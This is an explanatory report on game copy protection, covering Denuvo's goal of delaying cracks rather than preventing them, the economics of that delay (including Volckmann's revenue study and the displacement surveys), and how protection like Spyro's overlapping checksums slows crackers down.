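# Delaying cracks instead of preventing them as the goal of copy protection

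## What copy protection vendors promise

Copy protection is any technical measure a publisher adds to a program so that only people who paid for it can run it. On home computers, it is nearly as old as the commercial games industry. Early measures relied on deliberate irregularities in a floppy disk's format. Later ones required a word from the printed manual, a serial number or a disc in the drive. Publishers now sell many PC games through online shops such as Steam, whose software checks that the customer's account holds a licence. The industry calls such checks digital rights management, or DRM.

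A licence check alone gives little protection, because the pirate has the whole program and can change the part that does the checking. A hacker using the pseudonym MTW told Kotaku Australia in February 2016 that cracks for ordinary Steam games routinely appeared within minutes of release. Anti-tamper software is meant to protect the check by adding code that makes the program hard to analyse or change without breaking it. The best-known product is Denuvo Anti-Tamper, from the Austrian company Denuvo. The company told DSOGaming in late 2014 that its product was not DRM, since it manages no licences. Instead, it protects the licence systems of shops like Steam by preventing "debugging, reverse engineering and changing of executable files". Debugging means running a program step by step to observe what it does, and reverse engineering means studying the finished program to work out how it functions.

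The security firm Irdeto, which now owns Denuvo, describes the procedure on its current product page, *Video Game Anti-Piracy*. The software confirms with the shop that the player owns the game, issues a token tied to that player's hardware, and lets the game run only on a machine that matches the token. Someone who copies the files to a second computer must therefore also defeat the check to play the game there.

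### Cracks, bypasses and the people who make them

There are two ways to defeat copy protection, cracks and bypasses. A crack is a modified copy of a program with the protection removed or disabled. A bypass leaves the protection code in place but lets the program run without a licence, for example by intercepting the code's checks from outside. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, from spring 2026, makes much the same distinction.

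In August 2016, Denuvo faced a bypass and a crack within days of each other. According to TorrentFreak's *Denuvo Says It's Still Winning the War Against Games Pirates*, the cracker Voksi first found a loophole in Steam that let people play many Denuvo titles for free. A few days later, the group CPY released what TorrentFreak counted as the first full crack, though Kotaku Australia had already credited another group, 3DM, with breaking *Metal Gear Solid V*. A bypass like Voksi's stops working when the shop fixes the loophole, whereas a crack is a file that keeps working for the version of the game it was made for.

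Some releases don't fit the definitions neatly. DSOGaming pointed out in 2026 that Denuvo's code still runs in the background in some releases that people generally call proper cracks. This report also counts them as cracks, because their makers altered the program so that the protection no longer stops anyone.

Most crackers seem to crack games for status among their peers. Game Informer's *Game Piracy Isn't Dead, But It Is On Life Support* (2016) describes cracking groups as loose partnerships that compete for reputation anew with each game. Elmar Fischer, Denuvo's sales director, said in GamesIndustry.biz's *Denuvo* (2018) that for the crackers "it's really sport and they are idolised". The motive has hardly changed in forty years. Maher's *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 3* (2016), a history of 1980s copy protection, describes crackers as mostly teenagers who often found the protection more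 absorbing than the game.

Few people can crack modern copy protection. According to Tom's Hardware, apparently only two crackers, Empress and then voices38, were actively working on Denuvo between 2020 and 2025. In September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a US federal court over 26 games, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of those games, so it relies on the American rule against circumventing digital locks. The cracker replied on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal", VGC reports in *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games*. Denuvo does not know who the defendant is, and by October it was trying to find out, according to Wilson's *Denuvo seeks to unmask 'voices38' in ongoing DRM-cracking lawsuit*.

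Few people work on cracks, so a game can stay uncracked for months either because the vendor built strong protection or because the one or two people able to break it are busy with something else, which the vendor can't control.

### Why analysis always remains possible

A publisher can encrypt a game on the disk, but the player's processor can only run decrypted instructions, so the means of decrypting them must reach the player's machine. The decrypted program then sits in memory, where the machine's owner can inspect, halt and alter it. A commenter on security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) argued that offline protection must eventually fail because the attacker has everything needed to crack it. Games that need a constant connection to the publisher's servers are better protected, since part of what makes them work stays on those servers.

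The 1983 role-playing game *Ultima III* is a simple example. Each sector of an Apple II disk begins and ends with fixed marker numbers that help the drive find its place. Origin Systems, the game's publisher, replaced them with numbers that varied from track to track and even from sector to sector, and put the table of correct values inside the game's own disk-reading routine. An ordinary copying program could not make sense of the disk. But the game had to read its own disk, so the routine had to be in memory once the game had started, and an Apple II user could pause a running program and inspect the memory. Maher writes that the game "essentially cracks itself", because a cracker could save the routine, attach it to a standard copier and produce a readable disk.

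The argument depends on the owner being able to inspect every part of the machine, which is broadly true of a gaming PC. It also doesn't establish whether a determined person will need an afternoon or a year to finish the analysis, and vendors sell that extra time.

### Delay as the stated aim

By the early 1980s, publishers disagreed about how to respond to cracking. Some, Maher writes, accepted that their games were bound to be cracked, so they used simple schemes to deter casual copying and spent the money they saved on the games themselves. Others kept making their protection more elaborate. A handful of games held out for weeks or months, but most schemes lasted a day or two. Nick Andrew, an Australian teenager, took about two days to duplicate *Microsoft Adventure*, one of the first games with a protected disk, and cracked it soon afterwards.

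*Dungeon Master*, which the developer FTL released for the Atari ST in December 1987, was the main exception. FTL modified its own disk duplicator to write a "fuzzy" bit, a spot on the disk that a drive reads sometimes as one and sometimes as zero. The game read the spot repeatedly to check that the value changed. The value never changed on a copy, because an ST drive could write only ordinary bits. Pirates therefore had to crack the program itself, where FTL had scattered checks across half a dozen places, including the graphics file. A failed check had no visible effect until the game became unstable some minutes later, so one group after another released cracks that turned out not to work.

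The protection lasted more than a year. Doug Bell, who wrote its software side, recalled two decades later that he had always known it would be broken, but expected less damage the longer it held. He took the game's sales as proof that piracy costs developers real money and that secure protection is viable. Maher leans toward seeing the case as a historical aberration, and one unusually good game is weak evidence for protection in general. Bell's reasoning about time still carried over to later developers, including Insomniac Games with *Spyro: Year of the Dragon* in 2000.

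Denuvo built a product on that reasoning. The company was formed through a buyout of Sony DADC DigitalWorks, which made SecuROM, an earlier protection system that limited how many computers a buyer could authorise. SecuROM was unpopular, and Electronic Arts faced a class action over its use in the 2008 game *Spore*. Electronic Arts nevertheless became Denuvo's first customer, and Denuvo's software debuted in *FIFA 15* in September 2014.

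Denuvo did not claim that its new system was unbreakable. In the 2014 statement to DSOGaming, it wrote that "no system is infallible, including ours", and distanced itself from press reports that had used the word "uncrackable". Denuvo still maintained at that point that no working crack existed for any of its games, so the modest aim cannot have been merely an excuse invented after cracks appeared.

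A Denuvo spokesperson repeated this position in February 2016, telling Kotaku Australia that no product could stop piracy entirely and that the goal was to keep a game free of piracy during its initial sales period. The site reported that the company's target was at least 60 days. That October, after the summer's cracks, sales and marketing director Thomas Goebl said in MCV's *Denuvo on fighting the war against piracy* that "There is no such thing as unbreakable protection," and that the company always told its clients so. "Our scope is to prevent early cracks for every title," he said.

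Goebl also gave a commercial reason for delaying cracks, which is that once a pirated version is out, the publisher is competing with a free copy of its own game. The strategy depends on some impatient players buying the game in its first weeks because they cannot get it any other way. It does not require converting people who would never pay.

The period in question is the launch window: the first weeks after release, in which a game earns a large share of its revenue.

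A year later, in the autumn of 2017, the policy was under strain as crackers broke several big releases within hours. Denuvo began talking to Irdeto at about that time. Irdeto had a long record in protecting pay television and was a subsidiary of the South African group Naspers, according to TechCentral's *Naspers unit buys anti-piracy firm* (2018). It announced its purchase of Denuvo on 23 January 2018. According to its press release, Irdeto (2018), Denuvo was founded in 2013, had its head office in Salzburg and employed 45 people.

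Irdeto, Denuvo's new owner, continued to promise to delay cracks rather than prevent them. "There is no uncrackable product," Fischer told GamesIndustry.biz that August; "what we do is protect the initial sales." Neither he nor his colleague at Irdeto could supply figures showing how well this worked. In another interview that summer, PCGamesInsider.biz's *After a rough few years, anti-tamper specialist Denuvo says things are "back on track"*, he said that the period of protection varies by publisher and "can be two months, it can be two weeks". On its product page, Irdeto still promises only to "significantly delay cracking".

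A promise to protect a game through its most important sales period is easier to keep than it seems, because that period has no fixed length. Crackers broke the independent game *Inside* six weeks after its release. MCV could reasonably say that the protection had lasted through the most important sales period, but it fell short of Denuvo's own target of 60 days.

### What the strategy depends on

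Whether a delay is worth buying depends partly on how quickly the product's sales fall after release. If a game earns most of its money in its first two weeks, a crack in the second month does little harm. If it sells at a steady rate for years, the same crack exposes nearly all of its income, and the protection has to hold for as long as the game has buyers. Irdeto's datasheet *Anti-Tamper Technology* (2022) calls the first 14 days critical. The company has an interest in this claim because a short period is easier to protect, but its customers can check it against their own sales records.

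Vendors also make promises about how long protection will last. This is usually measured by the time to crack, the period between a program's official release and the first working crack or bypass. On its product page, Irdeto advertises an average of 180 crack-free days in one place and more than 365 in another, without reconciling the two figures. Averages also hide the cases that matter most to a publisher, where protection fails immediately. Schneier observed in 2017 that protection would look much less valuable to the people paying for it if it couldn't last a single day.

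How long protection lasts depends in turn on the vendor repairing it after it is cracked. Denuvo's chief executive, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, told MCV that after every crack the company works out how the cracker did it and updates the protection. For most of the product's history, Kotaku Australia explained, a crack worked on only one version of one game, and the cracker still had to do the work for the next. A vendor can tolerate many cracks of that kind, but a method that worked on every protected game at once would be a more serious problem.

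Publishers have to pay for copy protection and add it to their games. Since 2018 Denuvo has sold licences for a set duration, after which, Fischer told PCGamesInsider.biz, "there's no more anti-tamper". This pricing suits a strategy of delaying cracks, because a publisher can stop paying once the valuable weeks after release are over. Irdeto says that adding the protection typically takes less than a day, while Tom's Hardware calls the work difficult and full of performance traps.

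Copy protection also burdens paying customers. Tom's Hardware lists limits on activations, periodic contact with Denuvo's servers, the risk that a game stops working if those servers disappear, and slower performance, which Denuvo disputes. Customers had similar complaints in the 1980s, when the RapidLok system made Commodore 64 disk drives shake and chatter so badly that many owners believed it was damaging them. Maher thinks they were probably wrong, but he doubts that the extra sales were worth the loss of goodwill.

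The same three quantities matter for the weights of an AI model, where far more is at stake than with a game. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it, so a developer that installs weights on a customer's hardware faces much the same risk as a game publisher. Whether delay is a sensible goal for protecting weights depends on whether the harm a stolen copy can do fades with time, as a game's sales do.

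## What a delay is worth to a publisher

A crack can only take sales that the publisher has not yet made, so its cost depends on when it arrives. Let S(t) be the share of a game's lifetime revenue that is still to come at time t after release, where lifetime revenue means what the game would earn if nobody ever cracked it. Let d be the displacement, the share of sales lost because people use a pirated copy instead of buying. The share of lifetime revenue lost to a crack at time t is then:

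loss(t) = d × S(t)

Suppose a crack displaces 20 percent of the revenue a game would otherwise earn after the crack appears. A crack on day one then costs the publisher 20 percent of the game's total revenue, while one that arrives when a quarter of the revenue remains costs 5 percent. Delaying a crack is worth the displacement rate times what the game would earn uncracked during the delay, so a week of protection at release can be worth more than a year of it later on.

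How much more depends on the sales curve. Insomniac Games, whose protection of *Spyro: Year of the Dragon* rested on the same reasoning, estimated that a game makes 30 to 50 percent of its sales in the first two months. On those figures, 50 to 70 percent of the revenue comes later, so at 20 percent displacement, a crack after two months still costs the publisher 10 to 14 percent of total revenue. Two months of protection would therefore have saved at most half of what piracy could take.

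The table compares two invented games, both with 20 percent displacement. The first game's remaining revenue halves every three weeks, and the second game's every twelve. At the slower rate, about 40 percent of sales fall in the first two months, which is the middle of Insomniac's range.

| Time of crack | Fast seller: revenue still to come | Fast seller: loss | Slow seller: revenue still to come | Slow seller: loss |
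|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release day | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Week 3 | 50% | 10% | 84% | 17% |
| Week 6 | 25% | 5% | 71% | 14% |
| Week 12 | 6% | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Week 24 | under 1% | under 1% | 25% | 5% |

To keep the loss to 5 percent, the protection has to last six weeks on the fast seller and twenty-four on the slow one.

The formula treats displacement as constant, although people who want a game in its first week may be more willing to pay than people who come to it a year later. If so, early cracks do more harm than the formula implies, and late ones do less. The formula also leaves out any buyers that a crack brings in or that the protection drives away. A publisher knows its own sales curve, but displacement is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe what a pirate would have done without the pirated copy.

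### Volckmann's estimate

The best evidence on displacement for protected PC games is William Volckmann's paper *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, which appeared online in the journal *Entertainment Computing* in 2024. Volckmann is an economist and mathematician at the University of North Carolina's Institute for Private Capital. The paper covers 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and December 2022, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024).

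Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann had to use substitutes. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he combined the number of new Steam reviews with the average number of active players, using the player counts only for single-player games. Both numbers are public, and both tend to fall along with sales as a game ages.

That decline is also the main difficulty in measuring how piracy affects sales. Sales fall week by week whether or not anyone cracks the game, so a drop after a crack doesn't by itself show that the crack caused it. Volckmann therefore treated the timing of cracks as random. If it is, games that are still uncracked at the same age show how a cracked game would have sold without the crack, and the difference in sales measures the effect of piracy.

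He did check whether the timing was random. heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that neither price nor user ratings explained why some games were cracked sooner than others. TechSpot adds that popularity, genre and gameplay made no difference either, at least among games that cracking groups were interested in.

Volckmann estimates that a game cracked in its release week lost about 20 percent of its total revenue. A crack in week six cost about 5 percent, and from week twelve the loss was close to zero. The fast seller in the table has nearly the same losses. With Volckmann's estimates, the formula implies that a typical Denuvo game has earned about three quarters of its revenue after six weeks and almost all of it after twelve.

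Press reports gave the study's average as 15, 19 or 20 percent, but these figures measure different things. The 19 percent reported by KitGuru is the loss in each week that a crack is available, so it corresponds to d in the formula. A crack in the first week affects nearly every week of sales, so it reduces total revenue by about the same share, 20 percent.

The 15 percent is Volckmann's estimate of the mean share of total revenue that Denuvo protects across the games in the sample. The median is 20 percent, according to the abstract, which TweakTown's *Piracy can reduce sales revenues by 20%* quotes at length. A mean below the median makes sense if most games went uncracked long enough to keep nearly all the revenue piracy would have taken, while a minority were cracked early and kept little of it. KitGuru's report that Denuvo usually survived the first twelve weeks fits this explanation.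 heise describes the 15 and 20 percent as revenue lost over those weeks, which doesn't match the abstract.

### How far to trust it

HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* called the data "undeniable", which is too strong for one study of 86 games that had no sales figures. Most of the games went uncracked for more than twelve weeks, so there were fewer than four cracks on average for each week of the twelve-week curve.

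Using player counts and reviews in place of sales probably distorts the later part of the revenue curve most. Someone who finishes a single-player game in a fortnight drops out of the player count, but other people go on buying it. A person who buys a two-year-old game at a discount may also be less likely to review it than someone who bought it on release day. Both effects would make revenue seem to fall off sooner than it does, and a late crack seem less harmful than it is. Discounts have the opposite effect, because a copy sold late brings in less money than its review would suggest.

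These distortions affect the 19 percent displacement estimate less than the finding that protection stops mattering after twelve weeks. If reviews undercount buyers by the same proportion in cracked and uncracked games of the same age, the error cancels out when Volckmann compares them. It doesn't cancel out when he adds up the weeks to get a share of total revenue, because that share depends on how much each week contributes. Insomniac's figures also show a much slower sales curve, though they come from the era of boxed console games.

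The assumption of random timing also has a weakness, because the timing of cracks depended partly on which games the few active crackers chose. Hype may have predicted that choice even if price and ratings did not. A cracker who goes after the most talked-about release picks a game whose sales are likely to fall steeply once the talk dies down, even without a crack, and the method would then count some of that fall as an effect of piracy.

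It matters more to a publisher that Volckmann's baseline is a Denuvo game nobody has cracked, whereas a publisher has to choose between releasing a game with Denuvo and releasing it without. KitGuru applies his result to that choice when it reports that Denuvo games would earn 20 percent less without DRM. An unprotected game would certainly face piracy from the first day, but it would also keep the customers who refuse to buy anything with Denuvo. A study made up entirely of Denuvo games can't measure those sales, so the 20 percent is best read as the benefit of protection before subtracting any of its costs.

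It also applies to games whose publishers thought Denuvo worth paying for, presumably because they expected a lot of piracy. According to TechSpot, Volckmann told reporters that the decision should depend on how rampant piracy is, whether the protection would survive for a "meaningful period" and how strongly the developers feel about DRM.

### The wider argument over displacement

Economists disagreed about displacement long before Volckmann's study, and they still disagree about whether piracy lowers game sales at all. The most quoted evidence that it doesn't comes from a study that the Dutch research firm Ecorys did for the European Commission. The Commission decided in January 2014 to spend €360,000 on it, according to TorrentFreak's *EU Piracy Report Suppression Raises Questions Over Transparency*. The report is dated May 2015, but few people knew of it until September 2017, when many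 took it as a suppressed finding that piracy is harmless.

*Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2015) surveyed nearly 30,000 internet users in Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, France, Poland and Sweden about how much music, film, books and games they had consumed legally and illegally in the past year. Its central estimate for games was that every 100 illegal transactions led to 24 additional legal ones.

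Their "displacement rate" is the number of legal transactions lost for each illegal one, while d is the share of the publisher's sales lost. Converting one to the other requires knowing how much piracy there is. If pirates take one copy for every two the publisher sells, and 40 of every 100 pirated copies replace a purchase, the publisher loses about 17 percent of the sales it would otherwise have made. With less piracy, the publisher loses a much smaller share at the same displacement rate. Van der Ende and colleagues found a rate of 40 per 100 for recent top films, but put the total loss at only about 5 percent of sales.

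Pirates buy more games than other people in a simple comparison, because people who love games both buy and pirate them. Van der Ende and colleagues tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, something that affects how much a person pirates but has no other connection with how much they buy. They used people's attitudes to morally questionable behaviour unrelated to the internet. People who were more relaxed about such behaviour pirated more. If these attitudes affect buying only through piracy, any difference in buying between relaxed and stricter people must come from piracy.

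For games this is doubtful. Respondents with laxer attitudes reported more pirated games, but their total number of games was higher by almost twice as much. Perhaps piracy led them to buy more, or perhaps people with laxer attitudes just play more games. The survey can't separate the two, and van der Ende and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether moral attitudes are a valid instrument. They preferred them partly because the results were more believable than those from other instruments they tried, which gave effects ranging from minus 300 to plus 300 percent for some channels.

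The estimate is also very imprecise. The figure of 24 extra transactions per 100 pirated games has a standard error of 22, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 20 lost transactions to about 68 gained. Van der Ende and colleagues warn against giving the estimate much weight, and write that a failure to prove an effect does not mean there is none. Their legal transactions also include free games and games streamed from a server, so not every extra transaction would have earned a publisher the price of a game.

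The survey's prices are also much lower than those of a new release. For Germany, it used €5 to €7 as the market price of a game, and just over half of those who had pirated a game said they would have paid at least that much for the last one they pirated. A publisher can learn little from this about people who want a €60 game in its first week.

The study's most reliable result concerns films. For 100 top films from the previous three years, van der Ende and colleagues could compare the same person's viewing from year to year, which removes the problem of enthusiasts who do more of everything. The rate of 40 per 100 comes from this comparison. It fell to 20 for second viewings, perhaps because people are less willing to pay for something they have already seen. They also suspected that piracy harms older films less than recent ones. If the same is true of games, piracy displaces the most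 sales when a title is new, and the launch window deserves even more protection than the formula implies.

ISFE, the European trade body for game publishers, rejected the study. Its response, *Ecorys Analysis on the Impact of Copyright Infringement* (2018), complained that Ecorys had applied one method to industries with very different business models and had not properly consulted publishers. It also cited a literature survey in which 22 of 25 studies found that piracy reduced producers' revenue, but that count covers piracy in general, so it is weak evidence about games. ISFE offered no better number for games and said that the industry publishes no estimates of its losses because piracy affects companies so differently.

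A later survey came to the opposite conclusion about games. The University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law carried it out with Ecorys and with funding from Google (University of Amsterdam, 2018). *Global Online Piracy Study*, a summary on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, reports that the researchers questioned nearly 35,000 people in 13 countries. They found that pirated games displace legal consumption among adults, but found no such effect among minors. The uncertainty was again substantial, and the researchers suspected that they had overestimated the largest effect, which was on free games.

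The same survey found that at least 95 percent of pirates also consume content legally, and that the typical pirate legally consumes about twice as much as legal users who never pirate. Pirates are therefore mostly existing customers, which supports the vendors' view that some of them would pay if they had no alternative. The researchers also followed a few thousand people from 2014 to 2017 and found that a person's legal and illegal consumption tended to rise and fall together. They concluded that people decide on the spot whether to buy or pirate, which is the decision a delay is meant to influence.

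In 2016 the Chinese cracking group 3DM proposed to test whether cracks reduce sales. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Group Suspends New Cracks to Measure Impact on Sales* (2016) reports that the group would stop cracking single-player games from 8 February. Its leader, who calls herself Bird Sister, said that the group would check after a year "to see if genuine sales have grown". 3DM had been struggling for weeks to crack the Denuvo-protected *Just Cause 3*, and Kotaku suspected that the pause was connected with that frustration. That same month the group claimed to have defeated Denuvo.

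The pause could not have shown much. Other groups kept cracking games, and 3DM said that foreign groups' cracks would still appear on its forum, so Chinese players never lost access to pirated games. Sales in China were also changing for other reasons, and there was no comparison group. The pause seems to have produced no sales result. By the end of the year, 3DM was in a dispute with the Japanese publisher Koei Tecmo, which sued and won the equivalent of $245,000 in damages, according to Kotaku's *Tecmo Koei Defeats Major Chinese Piracy Group* (2017).

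A publisher can't get a value for d from the surveys or the 3DM pause. Volckmann's 19 percent is more relevant because it comes from comparing Denuvo games before and after a crack, but it is a single estimate. A cautious publisher would check whether protection is still profitable at a much lower value.

### What protection costs

Denuvo doesn't publish its prices. The most detailed figures come from documents that a ransomware gang stole from the German developer Crytek in 2020. According to press reports, Denuvo offered to protect *Crysis Remastered* for €126,000 to €140,000 for the first year and €2,000 for each month after that, plus a surcharge of €60,000 if players activated the game more than 500,000 times within 30 days. This offer was to one company for one game, so other publishers may have paid quite different amounts.

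The fee is small beside the revenue of a large game. The harm to players is harder to estimate, because the publisher loses money from it only if players respond by not buying. Protection code uses processor time, and the game can stutter if a developer puts that code in a part that runs often. Katsuhiro Harada, who led development of *Tekken 7*, blamed Denuvo in 2018 for drops in that game's frame rate. In 2021 the testing outlet Digital Foundry compared the retail version of *Resident Evil Village* with a cracked copy and found that the retail version stuttered where the cracked copy didn't. The publisher, Capcom, then released a patch that adjusted its anti-piracy technology and made the game run more smoothly. However, Capcom had added its own protection on top of Denuvo's, so the test doesn't show which of the two caused the stutter.

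Denuvo denies that its software noticeably slows games. Steeve Huin, an executive at Irdeto, told Ars Technica in 2023 that it had no perceptible effect on gameplay, and said the company hoped to let the press test protected and unprotected versions side by side. Such a test is needed because most public comparisons use versions of a game from before and after Denuvo was removed, and the patch that removes it often changes other things as well. The *Resident Evil Village* case shows that anti-tamper code can do visible harm when a developer integrates it badly, but not that Denuvo slows every game.

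Protection can also prevent paying customers from playing. In November 2021, owners of several Denuvo games could not start them for some hours, reportedly because an internet domain used by the activation system had expired. Cracked copies were unaffected. The failure showed that a protected game depends on a company other than the one that sold it.

*PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet*, from RSM, the business school of Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes a study by the school which suggested that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it. Lower ratings could mean lost sales, though some of the angry reviewers may have bought the game anyway. No one seems to have measured how many customers publishers lose because of Denuvo.

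### A break-even example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative, apart from the fee, which is the upper first-year figure in the Crytek documents. A publisher expects a game to earn €5 million if nobody pirates it. Displacement is 20 percent, and without Denuvo the game would be cracked on release day. Piracy then costs €1 million. Protection pays if

d × (share of revenue earned before the crack) × €5 million

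comes to more than the fee of €140,000. It does so once the game has earned 14 percent of its revenue. For the fast seller in the table, that takes less than five days, and for the slow seller about eighteen.

Now suppose the protection holds for six weeks. The fast seller avoids a loss of €750,000, which leaves the publisher €610,000 better off after paying the fee. The slow seller avoids a loss of only about €293,000, or about €153,000 after the fee.

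If the protection also puts off 3 percent of buyers, the publisher loses another €150,000. Protecting the fast seller is still clearly profitable, but the gain on the slow seller shrinks to about €3,000. If displacement is 5 percent instead of 20, six weeks of protection saves €187,500 on the fast seller, which is enough to cover the fee but not the fee plus the revenue lost from those buyers.

If piracy would displace 20 percent of revenue, a game that would otherwise earn less than €700,000 also can't recover a €140,000 fee, even if nobody ever cracks it. This helps explain why most games with Denuvo come from large publishers.

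The publisher has to decide whether to use protection before it knows how long the protection will last. If the game is cracked on release day, the publisher has paid the fee and lost the buyers who were put off by the protection, and has gained nothing. Volckmann's mean of 15 percent is useful here because it includes early failures as well as successes. For a €5 million game, it comes to €750,000, which more than covers both costs in the example. The mean only holds if crackers keep breaking new games about as often as they did between 2014 and 2022.

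### Removing the protection after launch

If most of the benefit of copy protection comes in the first weeks, but it annoys customers for as long as it stays, a publisher has reason to remove it later. The best-known early case is *Doom*, which Bethesda released in May 2016. A patch removed Denuvo that December, after crackers had broken the game. Some players took this as an admission of defeat, and some people speculated that Denuvo refunded publishers whose games were cracked early. Denuvo denied this and said the protection had held for nearly four months and had served its purpose by covering the initial sales period.

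Four months is more than enough by Volckmann's curve, but by the slower curve in the table, a crack at that point would still have cost about 7 percent of lifetime revenue. Either way, once a working crack of the current version was circulating, Denuvo no longer kept many pirates out of *Doom*, but its drawbacks for paying customers remained.

Volckmann recommends removing Denuvo as a general policy because he sees "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", meaning for more than three months. He suggests that removing it might also win over customers who dislike DRM. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* calls longer contracts "money down the drain".

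Publishers differ in how soon they remove Denuvo. TechSpot names Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and Square Enix among those that remove it some months after launch, but in KitGuru's view only a few companies do so within months and most take around a year. The Crytek terms suggest one reason for waiting that long, since a publisher that has paid for twelve months in advance saves no licence fee by removing the protection after three.

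Keeping the protection longer can also make financial sense, because a loss that is close to zero as a share of total revenue may still be larger than the fee. For the €5 million fast seller, a crack in week twelve would cost about €62,500, enough to pay for more than two and a half years of protection at €2,000 a month. At 20 percent displacement, an uncracked game has to earn only €10,000 a month to justify that fee. Many games earn that much long after release, particularly when a discount or an expansion brings in new buyers.

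Publishers have a reason to keep Denuvo even after a crack, because pirates can't play new expansions and updates until someone cracks the new version. Removing Denuvo also takes some work, since the developer has to build and test an unprotected version for each shop that sells the game. After removal, the game is usually protected only by the shop's own weak licence check.

The case for removing Denuvo therefore depends mainly on the customers it puts off. If a few hundred people a month would buy the game without Denuvo but not with it, the revenue from them would exceed the monthly fee and probably the losses to piracy as well. A publisher can't see those people in its sales records, but it can see the fee, which is small.

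## How protection software uses up a cracker's time

Protection software can make a game's code slow to take apart, though it can't hide the code from the person who owns the machine. Before releasing a crack, a cracker has to find the protection, work out what it does, disable it without damaging the game and test the result. Gavin Dodd's *Keeping the Pirates at Bay* (2001) is an unusually open account of how a developer can lengthen each step. Dodd was the programmer who protected Insomniac's PlayStation game *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*.

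### Protecting Spyro

Insomniac's previous game, *Spyro 2*, had what Dodd considered good copy protection, but crackers broke it in little more than a week. The protection checked that the console was playing from an original disc, and removing that check was enough to crack the game. For the next game, Dodd added code that checked whether anyone had altered the program, so crackers had to remove the disc check without triggering the new code.

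Each disc check needed the CD drive to itself for about ten seconds, which is a long time for a player waiting for a level to load. Although repeating the check throughout the game would have been simpler, Dodd wanted a test that used only what was already in memory, so that he could put it anywhere.

He used checksums, which are numbers computed from a block of data so that changing the data usually changes the number. The game computes the checksum while running and compares it with the expected value. But checksums are designed to detect accidental errors, and someone who alters data on purpose can make a second change that restores the original checksum. With a 16-bit checksum, adjusting 16 bits is enough.

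Overlapping checksums make this much harder. Suppose the checksum is plain addition and the data are the numbers 3, 8, 5, 1, 9 and 4, which add up to 30. A cracker who needs to change the 5 to a 6 can hide the change by turning the 1 into a 0. But if the game also adds up every second number, starting with the first, that total rises from 17 to 18, and the total of the first three numbers rises from 16 to 17. The cracker now has to satisfy three sums at once. Dodd's checksums were more elaborate than addition, but they overlapped in the same way, with each one starting at a different point in the data and stepping through it by a different amount.

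The game loaded sections of its code from the disc at different times, and these sections checked one another. When a section detected a change, it altered shared data so that all later checksums would fail too. The cracker then saw a failure far from its cause.

Dodd also made the checks hard to find and remove. He copied the checksum code into many places, in slightly different forms and mixed in with ordinary game code, so that removing one copy left the others working. He scrambled the code on the disc so that crackers couldn't simply search for it. Debugging the game could also set off the protection, because a debugger often pauses a program by writing a marker into its code, which changes the checksum. Each time this happened, the cracker had to spend more time restarting the game and the debugger.

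### Cracks that seemed to work

When the game detected a change, it kept running, because stopping at once would have shown the cracker where to look. Dodd built four layers of protection, including the original disc check, and each took effect at a different point in the game. Players of *Spyro* collect eggs and gems to open later levels, and one layer took some of these away, mostly in levels the player wasn't in at the time. The protection also caused odd crashes and randomly changed the language in the European version.

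Dodd assumed that crackers don't play the games they crack for very long, so they would remove the disc check, see the game run and release the crack. This happened several times. Pirates with a failing copy couldn't tell whether the crack was bad, they had applied it wrongly or the disc had burned badly. People who had played only briefly insisted that the crack worked. This confusion lengthened the delay, since nobody works on a new crack while everyone believes the old one is fine. The delayed faults FTL put in *Dungeon Master* had misled crackers in the same way thirteen years earlier.

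A working crack took more than two months to appear, and a crack for the European version took another month. One programmer had thought about protection methods on and off for about six months, then spent three to four weeks working on the protection. Those weeks made up slightly less than two percent of the game's budgeted programming time.

Besides taking up Dodd's time, the protection meant that preparing a disc took about three hours instead of two. Only Dodd could debug the protected versions. The protection's effects looked almost exactly like bugs, so testers had to visit every place that could trigger it and wait to see whether it went off by mistake. Dodd worried most about a false alarm, which would have spoiled the game for someone who had paid for it, and he kept a switch that could turn the protection off before release.

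Dodd never found out exactly how crackers broke the protection. He believed its weak point was the disc check, which ran only once, in a predictable place at startup. If crackers got past that check and then restored the original code in memory, the later checksums would find nothing wrong, however well they were hidden.

A comparison of two games from one studio is weak evidence, and some of the gain probably came from novelty. Dodd thought any new scheme has an advantage over reused code, even code that worked well before. This makes things harder for a company like Denuvo, which sells one product to many publishers and has to make it new for each of them.

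### Modern anti-tamper software

*Spyro* had to check for an original disc, while a modern PC game has to check that it is running on its buyer's computer. Denuvo issues a token for this purpose. If the game uses the token only for a yes-or-no test, a cracker who finds the test can force the answer to be yes. The protection is stronger if the game needs the token to calculate something.

Suppose a game uses the number 12 for the strength of gravity. The protected version calculates this number instead of storing it. The activation server sends a token with the value 47, and the game subtracts 35, a value it derives from the buyer's hardware. If someone copies the game and token to a computer whose hardware gives 61, gravity becomes −14 and everything falls upwards. The cracker can't fix this by reversing a yes-or-no check, and has to find the right number and where the game uses it. This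 is easy for one number but takes a long time for thousands spread across a game.

SecurityLab's *Why Denuvo Is So Hard to Crack* (2026), a post on a Russian security site, describes Denuvo as using the same principle of linked checks and late faults as Dodd's protection. Some of the data that protected functions need is correct only with the expected licence and computer. The checks run in menus, while levels load, during fights and before cutscenes, and they depend on one another. One computes a value, another uses it as a key, a third decrypts a piece of code with it and a fourth verifies the result. If a cracker removes one, the game may fail several minutes later in a different place. The post cites no primary sources, so its details are less certain than Dodd's description of his own work.

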